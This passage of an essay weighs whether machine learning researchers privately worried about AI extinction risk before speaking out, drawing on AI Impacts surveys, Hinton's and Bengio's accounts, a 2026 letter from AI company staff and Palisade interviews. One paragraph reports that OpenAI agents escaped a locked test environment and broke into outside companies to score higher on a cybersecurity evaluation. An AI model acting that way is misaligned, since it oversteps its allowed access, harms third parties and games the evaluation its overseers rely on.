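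The most useful number here would be how many machine learning academics signed the statement, but the list mixes AI experts with other public figures, and nobody seems to have published such a count. Even that count could understate how many researchers were worried. If 47% of the 2,778 people who took the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, that is about 1,300 respondents. Several hundred academic signatures would be striking for the field, but most of the worried researchers would still be missing from the list. Some of them never saw the statement, disliked its comparison with nuclear war, or don't sign public statements.

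The test is also limited because so few researchers spoke publicly. AI Impacts sent its 2023 survey to roughly 20,000 authors. Suppose 300 of them first became worried after ChatGPT and immediately said so in public. Newspapers would quote many alarmed scientists, but the share of worried researchers would rise by only 1.5 percentage points. AI Impacts could not have detected that rise, since a share based on the 149 answers from 2022 has a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers who spoke publicly could therefore have become worried only recently, even though the anonymous answers stayed level and the field as a whole had not become more worried.

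### What changed at the same time

Within a few months, ChatGPT changed the evidence researchers had about AI risk, the attention the subject received, and how much they risked by speaking about it. A professor who first mentioned extinction in April 2023 may have been shaken by what the new models could do, felt safer because others had spoken, or been asked by a reporter. Before 2023, researchers usually had to volunteer a worry about losing control of AI. Afterwards journalists often asked about it, so more people would have gone on record even if nobody had become more worried or less afraid to speak.

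The anonymous averages can also hide changes in individual views. If ten researchers in a hundred were alarmed by GPT-4 and another ten were equally reassured by how readily it followed instructions, the average would not change. AI Impacts published totals for each year rather than each person's answers over time, so we can't see how many people became more worried and how many became less.

Still, the comparison rules out some explanations. One is that machine learning researchers as a body thought the risk negligible until ChatGPT and then came to believe in it. Their anonymous estimates of the risk were already substantial in 2022 and had not risen by October 2023. Another is the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation, in which researchers were calm only because they hadn't heard the arguments. By the autumn of 2023 the arguments were hard for researchers to avoid, but this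 wider exposure did not make the average respondent more worried, which agrees with Field's finding that short texts had little effect.

The reputational and scope explanations both fit the events after 2022, because each predicts that researchers would say more in public even if their private probabilities stayed the same. Comparing people who saw the same evidence but had different amounts to lose could help distinguish the two. If fear of a penalty was the main obstacle, doctoral students and untenured staff should have been the quietest before 2023 and should have increased their public comments the most once the penalty shrank. If researchers had stayed quiet because the danger seemed remote, tenured professors should have changed about as much as their students.

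### Hinton and Bengio on their own silence

Without such data, the best evidence about individuals is their own accounts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, are the best-known researchers who began warning about AI in 2023, and both have explained why they did not do so earlier.

Hinton resigned from Google that spring. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and that he no longer thought so. His timeline had shortened at about the same time as those in the anonymous forecasts. By this account, he had little to conceal in 2021, because the danger seemed decades away.

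He also said that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider how it affected Google. That was a reason to hold back, and he evidently took it seriously enough to give up a job. But his concern was the effect on his employer, which is quite different from worrying that a reviewer will think you a crank, and it would not have applied to most of the academics whose papers are compared here.

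Bengio told a US Senate hearing in July 2023 that he and others had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only years or a couple of decades. He has also said that he had come across the arguments about catastrophe long before 2023 but gave them too little attention, partly because researchers find it hard to accept that work they are proud of could do great harm.

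This reluctance to face a question and fear of colleagues both keep an uncomfortable subject out of print, but they should look different in an anonymous survey. Someone who is afraid of colleagues can safely report their worry there, while someone who has avoided thinking about the subject has no settled worry to report and might type a low number just to get past the question. Bengio's reluctance is closer to the unfamiliarity explanation than to the reputational one, except that he had heard the arguments and had a motive for not thinking them through. *Diary of a Doomer* describes him as accepting the worry but giving it low priority, which fits the scope explanation better. Both descriptions are probably true of different years.

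Neither man gives fear for his standing among scientists as the main reason for his silence. But both were too eminent to have had much to fear. People also tend to remember their own motives in a flattering way, and changing your mind because the evidence changed is more flattering than staying silent for fear of looking foolish.

### The AI company employees of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a much larger group, made up of employees of leading AI companies, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at launch, all of them at companies building frontier models. The programmer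 and blogger Simon Willison (2026) later quoted a count of 1,324.

This letter and the 2023 statement came from different populations, so they can't be read together as a rising trend. The anonymous series also includes few company staff. Portfolio reports that the last AI Impacts survey probably undercounted researchers at frontier companies, which have been publishing less and less at the venues it drew on. AI Impacts collected those answers nineteen months before the letter. So nobody can say whether the signatories' private views had changed or only their willingness to sign.

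It is also hard to judge how much people risked by signing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist. An Anthropic employee who also signed was hardly defying the company, and on some teams refusing may have been more awkward. The letter's request was also milder than a belief in extinction would suggest, so a person could sign because they wanted a way to slow AI development to exist, without expecting anyone to need it.

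Only a week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called it the first he had felt "viscerally". As in 2023, a frightening demonstration came just as speaking out became safer, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

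The academics' anonymous answers show no sign that demand for slower progress had been building among them. In 2023, about 35% said that slower global progress would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% said so, and the same share preferred faster progress. Support for "much slower" progress did grow, from 5% to 9%.

That September, Jacob Coxon made the most direct claim that people in the field spoke differently in private and in public. He had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in conversations he had heard. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment,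 as bluntly putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

Coxon had worked with the people he was describing, so he is a better witness than most. If he is right, concern for their reputations still affected what some people said in public three years after the subject had become respectable. But he was describing a difference in tone among people who already talked about the risk. Executives also have to think about investors and regulators when they choose their words, whereas a doctoral student writing a paper in 2021 did not.

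Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of the leading laboratories and has released 12. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half. Palisade says the group isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The private opinions we would most need to know are those of the colleagues who declined or weren't asked.
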